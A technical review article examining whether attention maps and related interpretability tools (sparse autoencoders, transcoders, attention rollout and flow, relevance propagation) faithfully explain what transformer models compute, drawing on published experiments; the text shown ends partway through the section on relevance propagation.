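# Are the structures found inside attention models faithful explanations of their behaviour?

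## What are these internal maps, and what would make one a faithful explanation?

An attention model is a neural network that takes its input as a series of positions (fragments of words in a text, patches of an image, amino acids in a protein) and repeatedly moves information from one position to another. It does this using numerical weights that anyone with access to the model can record and plot. The best-known kind is the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. Nearly all large language models now use some version of it. Vaswani and colleagues plotted attention weights in an appendix and suggested that attention might make models easier to interpret.

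Many of these plots look meaningful. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, recall early examples in which one part of a model linked "her" to "lawyer" and another linked "baked" to "cake". People ask at least three questions about such plots, and often confuse them: whether the plot matches what a person expects or what is true of the outside world, whether the model's output depends on the structure shown, and whether knowing that structure lets anyone predict or change what the model does. From the link between "her" and "lawyer" alone, we can answer only the first question, and only because English speakers know that the two words should be linked.

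### How attention moves information

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. Each position then carries a vector, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. The two main kinds of layer are MLP layers, which are small feed-forward networks that process each position separately, and attention layers, which move information between positions using several heads in parallel.

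Take one head, and write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. Three learned matrices turn $x_i$ into a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

Queries and keys serve only for matching. The score between a reading position $i$ and a source position $j$ is the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$, divided by the square root of the key's length $d_k$:

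$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The division keeps scores from growing with the size of the vectors, which would push the next step into a range where the model learns very slowly. That next step, the softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}$$

The table $A$ is the head's attention map, and a single entry is an attention edge. Saying that position $i$ "attends" to position $j$ means only that $A_{ij}$ is sizeable. Because of the exponential, a position whose score is 2 higher than another's gets about 7.4 times the weight. The weights in each row add up to a fixed total, so each weight depends on all the scores in its row. Models that write text from left to right also set the scores of later positions to minus infinity, so that no position can use information from later ones.

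The head then averages the values with these weights and multiplies the result by an output matrix:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$$

The original transformer had eight heads per layer, each working in 64 dimensions of a 512-dimensional stream. Its formula joins the heads' results end to end and then multiplies them by an output matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that this is equivalent to running each head separately and adding up the outputs, so it makes sense to study, or remove, one head at a time.

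They also regrouped the matrices. The scores depend on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only through the product $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, and the output depends on $W_V$ and $W_O$ only through $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. Leaving out the scaling factor:

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

The query-key weights settle where a head looks. The value-output weights settle what it copies from there.

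This split explains some odd mistakes. In a model with a single attention layer, a head can attend from "in" or "at" back to an earlier "keep" and make a particular next word more likely. One table of weights pairs "keep" with the current word and another pairs it with the next word, but nothing in the head handles all three together. So a head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also do the same for "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues frequently found errors of this sort in their small models. The attention map alone would not have revealed them, since it shows $A$ but not $W_{OV}$.

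### Features and the dictionaries that find them

The vectors in the residual stream are hard to read number by number. Researchers therefore look for features, directions in a model's activations that stand for a recognisable property of the input, such as "this token is a first name". The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

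$$x \approx b + \sum_m a_m f_m$$

Here the $f_m$ are the feature directions, $b$ is a constant, and nearly all the strengths $a_m$ are zero on any given token. A person or another model then looks at the texts that activate each feature and names it. Whatever the sum does not reproduce is left as an error term.

An SAE re-describes a state of the model, while a transcoder replaces a step of its computation by taking an MLP layer's input and reproducing that layer's output. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, 2024) describes it as a wider, sparsely active substitute for a densely active layer. The transcoder is trained to keep both its reconstruction error and its total feature activity low, while the language model stays frozen. The transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 features per layer. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* replaces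 all the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with a "cross-layer" transcoder, whose features can write to every later layer. The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes are the features active on one prompt and whose edges are their contributions to one another.

### Three kinds of picture

The simplest kind of map is an activation visualisation, which marks the tokens on which one head or feature is active, usually over many texts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool of this kind for heads, which colours every token by the largest attention weight it gives to any position. In one text the brightest word is "gleam", and hovering over it shows that it attends to the line break after "dream". Such displays are now common. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. "Sparse" here refers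 to how seldom a unit is active, or how few features are active at once. It applies only loosely to connections, because each display shows a single unit.

The attention map is a pairwise map between positions, and the link from "gleam" to the line break is one of its edges. Sparse connectivity means that each position puts nearly all its attention weight on a few source positions. An ordinary softmax gives every allowed position a weight above zero, so drawing a sparse map from its weights requires choosing a cut-off below which links are left out.

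The same edge can be broken down into features. Replacing $x_i$ and $x_j$ in the score formula with their sums of features and multiplying out turns the score into a sum of terms, one for each pairing of a reading-side feature with a source-side feature (plus the constants and errors). Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, call this QK attribution. For "gleam", the top pair joins a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The corresponding breakdown of what the head copies gives only "the current token is a line break" leading to "say a line break". So the rhyme helps select the place, but the head passes on a hint that the line should end, even though the top pair alone makes it look like a head for rhyme.

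In feature-to-feature maps, sparse connectivity means that a few pairs of features make up most of the attention score. Kamath and colleagues note that they have explained the score and not the attention weight, which also depends on the scores of all the competing positions.

Latent-to-position maps come from models that place a small set of extra vectors, called latents, between the input and the rest of the network. A latent belongs to no single input position. It supplies the query, and the input positions supply keys and values. Jaegle, Gimeno and colleagues (2021), in *Perceiver*, used 512 learned latents to read the 50,176 pixels of an image. This requires about 26 million weights, compared with 2.5 billion if every pixel attended to every other. One latent's row of weights, laid over the image, forms a heat-map of where that latent reads. In a sparse map, each latent reads from few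 positions. *Dynamic Query Selection for Fast Visual Perceiver* (2022) reports an extreme case in which each of a model's 64 latents had an average map that settled on a single patch of the image. According to the paper, this left the model very similar to an ordinary vision transformer, so a very clean map can also mean that the latents are gathering very little information.

Slots need separate treatment because the numbers in their maps mean something else. A slot is a latent that competes with others for positions. In *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020), the softmax runs across the slots, so the weights add up to 1 for each input position, not for each slot. *When Slots Compete* (2026) likens the procedure to a learned form of clustering. Suppose a slot's shares of three patches are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. The method divides these by their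 sum, 2.0, so the slot's input is weighted 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 across the patches. Slot maps can therefore be sparse in the sense that nearly every patch goes to one slot, even when a single slot reads from hundreds of patches.

### Observation and intervention

All of these maps come from observing a model as it runs. Even QK attribution, which is exact arithmetic, describes a single unaltered run. To learn whether the output depends on a structure, one has to change the structure and run the model again.

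The bluntest way is ablation, which removes a component's contribution. The experimenter can set it to zero, to its average over a dataset, or to its value on another input. Zero is often a value the component never takes in normal use, and Kadem and Zheng note that averages reduce the risk of such unnatural values. To ablate a transcoder feature, the experimenter sets the feature to zero, computes how much the transcoder's output changes, and adds that change to the output of the real MLP layer.

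Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the corresponding activation from another. The tutorial *how to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines* starts by patching the residual stream, using the prompt "Her name was Alex Hart. Tomorrow at lunch time Alex", which "Hart" is likely to follow. One could run the model on the same text with a different surname, copy its residual stream at one position and layer into the original run, and see whether the prediction shifts. Doing this for every position and layer shows where information about the surname moves through the model.

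Steering adds or subtracts a feature's direction during a run. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". When they removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only from the keys of the heads involved, the model stopped repeating the name and offered generic aunt names. The attribution had picked out those features beforehand, so this is decent evidence that the model uses them in this prompt. But they had to change roughly 3 to 10 percent of all heads to get this effect. Fewer than half as many were enough when the attention patterns of the other heads were frozen, which fits their guess that later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. So if ablating one component changes little, that does not show that the model wasn't using it.

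Software such as *circuit-tracer* now computes attribution graphs and lets users set features to arbitrary values in the same session. Researchers also ablate and patch whole circuits, which are subsets of components said to carry out a task, though how to score the results is a separate question.

### Plausible and faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. They wrote after a 2019 dispute over attention weights, which Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) survey in *Is Attention Explanation?*

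They argue that people should not judge faithfulness, because anyone who already understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlighted words have nothing to do with how the model decides. Since an explanation has to simplify, they doubt that any can be perfectly faithful, and they ask for degrees of faithfulness on particular tasks and inputs. There is still no general measure of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls it an open validation problem, because researchers can only use stand-ins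 for faithfulness and these need not measure the same thing.

A more exact definition comes from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call an attribution faithful only relative to a model, a stated family of interventions and a tolerance $\xi$. It must meet two conditions:

- **Agreement.** The attribution predicts the effect of each intervention before anyone carries it out. If $\hat{\Delta}$ is the predicted change in the model's score for an output and $\Delta$ the observed one, then $|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \le \xi$.
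- **Validity.** The training prepared the model for these interventions, so that its response to them is more than a guess about inputs or internal states it has never met.

A small example shows why the definition should include the family of interventions. An attention head gives three tokens, A, B and C, weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Per unit of weight, their values add 0.1, 2 and −1 to an answer's score. The tokens therefore contribute 0.07, 0.40 and −0.10, for a total of 0.37. B contributes the most, even though A gets far more attention.

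The experimenter can then remove one token at a time, either by blanking out its value and leaving the other weights unchanged, or by deleting the token, in which case the softmax redistributes the token's weight between the other two.

| Token | Weight | Contribution | Change when its value goes to zero | Change when the token goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.07 | −0.07 | +0.63 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.40 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
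| C | 0.1 | −0.10 | +0.10 | +0.15 |

For the first intervention, the contributions predict every change exactly, and B matters most. For deletion, they predict the effect of removing B well, C tolerably, and A badly, with even the sign wrong for A. A adds almost nothing itself, but it takes up weight that would otherwise go mostly to B, so deleting it raises the score from 0.37 to 1.00. Which token mattered most therefore depends here on what counts as taking a token away.

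Agreement tests an explanation's numerical predictions but not the names it gives to variables. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The attribution may correctly predict the effect of every intervention on that variable while the label misleads readers. They are also sceptical of SAEs, citing work in which different random starting points gave different sets of features. An SAE can reconstruct an activation well even if its features are not the units the model computes with. The Aunt Sally experiment shows that some SAE features do pass a test of agreement, but training an SAE does not guarantee that they will.

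Validity is the harder condition to apply to existing models. Guide Labs trained its own model, Steerling-8B, on texts with masked tokens, so masking a token gives it a kind of input it was trained on. The company also built the last step before the output as a plain sum over named concepts, so their contributions add up exactly. Guide Labs has an interest in promoting a standard its product meets, and it makes no such promise about individual attention heads. Ordinary language models are trained only to predict the next token, usually with no positions blanked or heads silenced. A strict reading of validity would rule out most of the ablation results for these models. It seems more sensible to treat validity as a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg proposed for faithfulness as a whole, and to give more weight to tests that keep the model closer to its states in normal use.

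## Do raw attention weights show which inputs a prediction depended on?

For years, researchers in language processing printed an attention map beside a model's prediction and treated the highlighted words as the reason for it. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice and concluded that it is misleading. They worked mainly with BiLSTMs, which read a text word by word in both directions and produce one vector $h_t$ for each word. None of their models was a transformer. A single attention layer takes a weighted sum of the vectors, and a final layer turns that sum into a prediction. Each text has only one attention map, and only the final layer comes after it, so this should be a favourable case for reading attention as an explanation.

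### Comparing the weights with other importance scores

If the weights show which words mattered, they should roughly agree with other ways of measuring that. Jain and Wallace used two. The gradient of the output with respect to a word measures how steeply the prediction changes as that word's input changes slightly (they held the attention weights fixed while computing it). Leave-one-out deletes the word, runs the model again and records the change in output. They then compared each ranking of the words with the attention ranking using Kendall's tau:

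$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs of words in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which contains sentences from film reviews, the correlation with gradients was about 0.4, so the two rankings ordered roughly 70 percent of word pairs the same way. On 20 Newsgroups, where the model sorts posts about baseball from posts about hockey, it was about 0.1, or 55 percent of pairs. Leave-one-out gave slightly lower figures on SST and similar ones on 20 Newsgroups. When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with a simple averaging encoder, which transforms each word separately, the correlations with gradients rose to 0.69 and 0.65.

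How much this counts against attention depends on how far the other scores can be trusted. Gradients measure the effect of tiny changes to the input, and a word can matter a great deal without having a large gradient. Leave-one-out can understate the importance of redundant words. If a review contains both "waste" and "awful", deleting either may change the prediction little because the other is still there. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither score is ground truth. But when many people say that a prediction depended on a word, they mean that deleting the word would change the prediction, and leave-one-out measures this directly. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) still uses leave-one-out as the reference for judging other methods on BERT, an early transformer language model. So the low correlations do show that attention predicted the effects of deletion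 poorly in the models Jain and Wallace tested.

Tau can also be low because a long text has many irrelevant words, whose more or less random ranking pulls it towards zero. Jain and Wallace reply that such noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, yet on nearly every dataset those two agreed with each other much better than attention agreed with either. Their reply seems right, though attention may still agree with the other scores on the few most important words.

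### Changing the weights of a trained model

Jain and Wallace's best-known example is a film review containing the words "what a waste of time". The model gives it a score of 0.01, which is strongly negative, and puts much of its attention on "waste". Jain and Wallace found a different set of weights that highlights "was" instead and also gives 0.01. Even randomly shuffling the original weights typically changed the score by only 0.006.

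They repeated both experiments across their datasets. For the shuffling test, they randomly reordered each text's weights 100 times and took the median change in output. For the adversarial test, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing a text classifier's output by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference between two sets of weights by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical sets to about 0.69 for sets with no overlap. For many texts, the search found weights close to the maximum divergence. The clearest exception was spotting diabetes in hospital discharge summaries. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights often changed its output a lot, probably because a few words determine the answer.

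Some simple algebra explains why adversarial maps are so easy to find. Leaving out a constant, the output of a two-way classifier is

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t z_t\Big), \qquad z_t = \theta \cdot h_t$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight on word $t$, $\theta$ holds the final layer's weights, and $\sigma$ squashes the sum into a probability. Any other weights with the same weighted sum give the same output. An average review in the IMDB dataset has 179 words and therefore 179 weights, which have only two equations to satisfy: they must add up to 1 and they must reproduce the sum. That leaves 177 independent directions in which the weights can move without changing the prediction at all.

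Finding another attention map that gives the same output does not refute the original as an explanation. "Waste" and "was" may each be enough for a negative prediction, a possibility Jain and Wallace allow for. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) defines a projection of the weights that leaves the model's predictions unchanged. The original and adversarial weights have the same projection, so the two maps differ only in parts that don't affect the output. This removes the apparent contradiction, but someone looking at the raw map still can't see which parts those are.

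The shuffling result is harder to dismiss, because if almost any arrangement of the weights gives the same answer, the answer did not depend on the model attending to "waste" in particular. The word may still have affected the answer through the encoder.

Working independently, Serrano and Smith ran an easier test of attention in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019). They checked only whether the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, not whether they rank the original words. In trained classifiers with five or ten classes, they set some weights to zero, scaled up the rest to sum to 1 again, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Removing the item with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, so the weights carry some information. But in the models they tabulate, which typically weigh ten or fewer sentences, in 84 to 90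 percent of texts neither removal changed the class.

Serrano and Smith then removed items in order of attention weight until the predicted class changed, and repeated the test in order of the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. For every model with a context-mixing encoder, the gradient order changed the class with fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. This comparison avoids the problem that gradients are only a proxy, because they scored both rankings by the number of removals needed.

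### Training a model to attend differently

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the argument from alternative maps. They point out that a trained component computes the attention weights from the same hidden vectors the weights are then applied to, and that the final layer has learned to work with the result. Jain and Wallace replaced the computed weights with new ones chosen separately for each text, so they had not shown that any single model would attend in those ways across a whole dataset.

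Replacing a model's attention weights after training tests whether its output depends on them, while training a new model tests whether a different way of attending could produce the same predictions. Replacement is the more direct test of why a given model made a given prediction, even though it puts the model into states that never occur in normal use. Such states are a concern mainly because they can cause large but meaningless changes in output, so they are less of a problem for Jain and Wallace's result, which was a lack of change.

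Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, all on two-way classifiers. They first trained models that had to give every word equal weight. This lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) only from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups and from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News, a news-sorting task. They dropped both datasets because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This removes the weakest of Jain and Wallace's correlations from their evidence. But unneeded attention does not explain low correlations in general, because attention agreed with gradients about as well on AG News as on SST. The same check is useful for transformers. *Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (2024) describes a small model that learns to fill in missing entries of a matrix. Early in training, forcing all its heads to attend uniformly left the error on the missing entries at 0.2236, so there was no point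 in interpreting its attention maps at that stage.

Next they retrained the standard model from eight random starting points to see how much attention maps vary by chance. On SST the maps stayed much the same. For patients without diabetes they varied a lot, which makes the adversarial maps for those cases less impressive. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) also found very unstable attention on some datasets. In an experiment it calls preliminary, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compared ten slightly perturbed variants of a language model and found an average rank correlation of 0.637 between their attention-based rankings of the same words. Unstable maps are a good reason not to draw general conclusions from one training run, but they are weaker evidence against faithfulness, since two models that attend differently may also compute differently.

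In the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter took the attention weights from the trained BiLSTM, froze them, and used them to weight the words in a much simpler model that looks at each word in isolation. The last test was an adversary that they trained as a complete model. Its loss for each text was

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term penalises predictions that differ from those of the original model $b$, the second rewards attention that differs from $b$'s, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The simple model was also given the adversary's weights. The table shows F1 scores.

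| Dataset | BiLSTM, learned weights | BiLSTM, equal weights | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, its own learned weights | Simple model, BiLSTM's weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
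| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

The simple model did better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, and it mostly did much worse with the adversary's weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that trained attention is not arbitrary. It is good evidence that attention finds words that are informative about the task. But those words are informative because of what the reviews and medical records contain, so the result doesn't show whether the BiLSTM's own output depended on giving them the most weight.

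The adversary matched the original model's F1 score on all four datasets while its attention differed by a divergence of at least 0.4. Larger divergences lowered the score on some tasks. At about 0.65, it had fallen to 0.690 on diabetes but was still 0.811 on SST. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that attention is easy to manipulate, but think that Jain and Wallace's method greatly exaggerates how easy. In one positive review, Jain and Wallace's search put all the weight on one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still spread its attention over several. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that adversarial training failed to produce different attention in question answering and in judging whether one sentence follows from another. Alternative attention patterns may be easiest to find in two-way classification.

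### Why a position is not the same as its word

The adversary could ignore the informative words and still predict well because a BiLSTM's vector for one word also contains information about the others. After the model reads "what a waste of time" in both directions, the vector at "was" may be nearly as negative as the one at "waste". If both have $z_t = -4.6$, the output is 0.01 however the attention is divided between them. The attention map correctly shows which position the last layer read from, but not necessarily which word the prediction depended on.

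Serrano and Smith's comparison of encoders supports this explanation. In models with a single attention layer over all the words, they could often remove a large part of the text's vectors before the predicted class changed if the encoder was recurrent. The class changed much sooner if the encoder mixed only neighbouring words, and sooner still if it did no mixing. Without mixing, attention also ranked items about as well as gradients or better. The averaging encoder's higher correlations in Jain and Wallace's experiments fit the same pattern.

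Transformers mix information between tokens in every layer, so an input can affect a prediction indirectly, through other tokens. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) studied safety verdicts in vision-language models, which take both images and text, using pairs of prompts that differ in one word. Blocking the final token from attending to that word, in all layers at once, preserved at least 92 percent of the difference between the two verdicts. The information had already moved to the tokens after the word, and the final token got it from them. Blocking the final token from attending to those later tokens, in the layers that mattered most, preserved only 18 to 51 percent. The attention weight between the final token and the word, whether high or low, would therefore have been a poor guide to how much the verdict depended on the word. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) describes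 information moving in the same way, from a question to the punctuation after it and then to the answer.

### Averaging many heads

A modern language model also has many attention maps. The smallest of Meta's Llama 3.1 models has 1,024 heads, and a common shortcut is to average their weights. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) tested how well this average predicts the effect of removing parts of the input. They removed random subsets of the words or sentences in a prompt and recorded how the probability of the model's original response changed. The average did poorly for Phi-3.5-mini, and earlier work had found it reliable for some models and very inaccurate for others. For a question about a kicker's shortest field goal, the average gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token, even though one head in layer 19 attended strongly to the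 three distances "27", "21" and "25".

So they learned a separate coefficient $\theta_h$ for each head and scored a piece of the input, $s$, as

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_h \theta_h\, \bar{A}_h(s)$$

where $\bar{A}_h(s)$ is the total weight that head $h$ gives to $s$, averaged over the tokens of the response. They fitted the coefficients on 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each. The resulting scores beat gradients and did about as well as running many new ablations for every prompt. This is the best evidence in favour of attention weights: they contain much of the information needed to predict what the model depends on. But the ablations were needed to work out which heads to listen to, and nothing in the maps themselves supplies that.

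It makes sense that raw attention weights give some indication of which inputs a prediction depended on. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) argues that an attention weight scales how much a position can add to the next vector, so removing a heavily weighted region should tend to matter more. In *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026), masking the image regions that the paper's vision-language model attended to most lowered accuracy on a visual search benchmark from 83.8 to 36.5 percent, while masking the same number of random regions lowered it only to 77.7. However, the benchmark asks about small details in large images, so any system would fail if the relevant detail were hidden. The result shows that the model attends to the region containing the answer, but it is weaker evidence about how the model uses the information there.

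*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) examined two transformers trained on gene activity in single cells. Their attention reflected known biology, with protein interactions in early layers and gene regulation in later ones. However, ablating the heads that seemed to track regulation did not harm the models' performance, so their output does not appear to depend on those heads.

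### Attention sinks

In many language models, most of the attention goes to a token that carries little information. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, call such a token an attention sink when it draws a disproportionate share of attention. In language models the sink is usually the first token, often a marker that opens every text. In BERT it is often a separator, and in vision transformers it is a patch of background. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that on a typical prompt almost 80 percent of the attention in the largest Llama 3.1 model (405 billion parameters) goes to the opening marker.

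The usual explanation starts from the softmax, which forces each row of weights to add up to 1 even when a head has found nothing relevant. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the model Gemma 7B that attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the opening marker. The marker's value vector is the smallest in the example they plot, so attending to it adds very little to the residual stream. The head is then in effect switched off, even though the attention map shows a weight close to 1. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that models with an extra learned key whose value was fixed at zero performed comparably, but the sink moved from the first token to that key, so much of the attention went to something that contributed nothing.

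Sinks still affect the model's predictions. Barbero and colleagues trained small models with the marker always in first place, then removed it. The sink disappeared and the prediction loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. They argue that sinks keep tokens from mixing too much, because attention given to the marker doesn't go to other tokens. In Gemma 7B, changing "greatest" to "best" disturbed the other positions far more after they removed the marker. Token A in the earlier worked example had the same effect.

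The sink's own contribution is not quite zero either. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) shrank the first token's value vector in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without changing its attention weight, and the model's predictions got steadily worse. They found that this vector points slightly against those of the other tokens and so cancels some of the noise from many small weights. Raw weights also mislead for reasons other than sinks. In a test on four language models, they left sinks out, ranked the other tokens in four ways, and blanked out the values of the top-ranked or bottom-ranked ones. Ranking by raw attention weight still did worst, and simply multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector gave a better ranking.

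## Do maps corrected for values and depth come closer to what the model uses?

A raw attention map shows how much weight a position gets, but not the size or direction of the value vector that the weight multiplies. It also leaves out the MLP layers, the vector each position carries forward in its residual stream, and the mixing of tokens in earlier layers. Maps corrected for these gaps usually do better than raw attention, but which correction does best depends on the model and the test.

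### Weighting by the values

The simplest correction multiplies each attention weight by the length of the vector that the head copies:

$$\|A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j\| = A_{ij}\, \|W_{OV}\, x_j\|$$

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, applied this correction to BERT on 992 pairs of paragraphs from Wikipedia. Within a head, vector lengths typically varied by about 22 percent around their average, so the correction is modest for many words. It matters most for BERT's sinks, such as the separator token, for which the rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69. Heads tended to attend to this token most when its vector was shortest. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, while the average attention weight hardly depended on how common a word was. BERT therefore reduces the contribution of common words through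 their values, which the raw map doesn't show.

However, a length has no sign, so a token that lowers the answer's score, like the third token in the earlier worked example, looks the same as one that raises it. Lengths also don't show that two long vectors cancel out when they point in opposite directions. To tell whether a token raises or lowers the score, one has to measure its value along a direction that matters for the output.

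### Rollout and flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways of tracing attention back through the layers to the original tokens. Both start by averaging a layer's heads into one map $A^{(\ell)}$ and mixing it in equal parts with the identity matrix $I$, which represents each position keeping its own vector:

$$\hat{A}^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2} A^{(\ell)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I$$

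Attention rollout then multiplies the results together, from the last layer to the first:

$$R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \hat{A}^{(L-1)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(1)}$$

Take a model with two tokens and two layers, whose maps are

$$A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.6 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.6 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

Mixing in the identity and multiplying gives

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.72 & 0.28 \\ 0.36 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}$$

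In the second layer's raw map, position 2 gives position 1 a weight of only 0.2, but rollout gives token 1 a share of 0.36 in the final vector at position 2. Three quarters of that share (0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27) comes from what position 2 took from token 1 in the first layer.

These shares would be exactly right if the heads copied vectors without changing them and the model had no MLPs. If the first layer instead reverses the sign of everything it copies, the final vector at position 2 is 1.04 times token 2's vector minus 1.04 times token 1's. The two tokens now count equally, in opposite directions. But the attention maps are the same, so rollout still gives 0.36 and 0.64.

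Attention flow treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and finds the largest flow from the final position to each token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, token 1 gets 0.3 by one path and 0.1 by the other, for a total of 0.4, and token 2 gets 0.8. Abnar and Zuidema compute each flow separately, so the flows needn't add up to 1. The amount of computation grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, and *AtMan* (2023) rejects the method as too demanding for large language models.

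Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the missing verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and compared the effects with each map. For the last layer, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. That is a large gain, but raw attention in the first layer, where little mixing has happened yet, already reached 0.69. On DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT used to classify film reviews, the correlations with gradients were 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14, so the correction made almost no difference.

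*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout also scores image patches the same way whichever class the model favours, so it can't explain why a model chose one class over another. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses words such as "influence" only for what the rollout matrix encodes, not for what happens to the model's hidden vectors. This narrower reading of rollout seems right.

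### Passing relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and divides it among the inputs, layer by layer, so that the total stays the same. In a linear layer, each input $i$ receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\, R_j$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the input multiplied by its weight. If a unit has a relevance of 10 and two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to it, they get 7.5 and 2.5. In a purely linear network, the final scores equal the effects of removing each input. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted the method to the transformer early on, using it to score heads instead of inputs.

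Attention is harder to handle because it multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the input. One variant, CP-LRP, holds the attention weights fixed and passes all the relevance to the values. Another, AttnLRP, gives half to the values and half to the weights, then passes the weights' half through the softmax to the queries and keys. Unlike CP-LRP, AttnLRP can therefore credit a token for making a head attend to another position.

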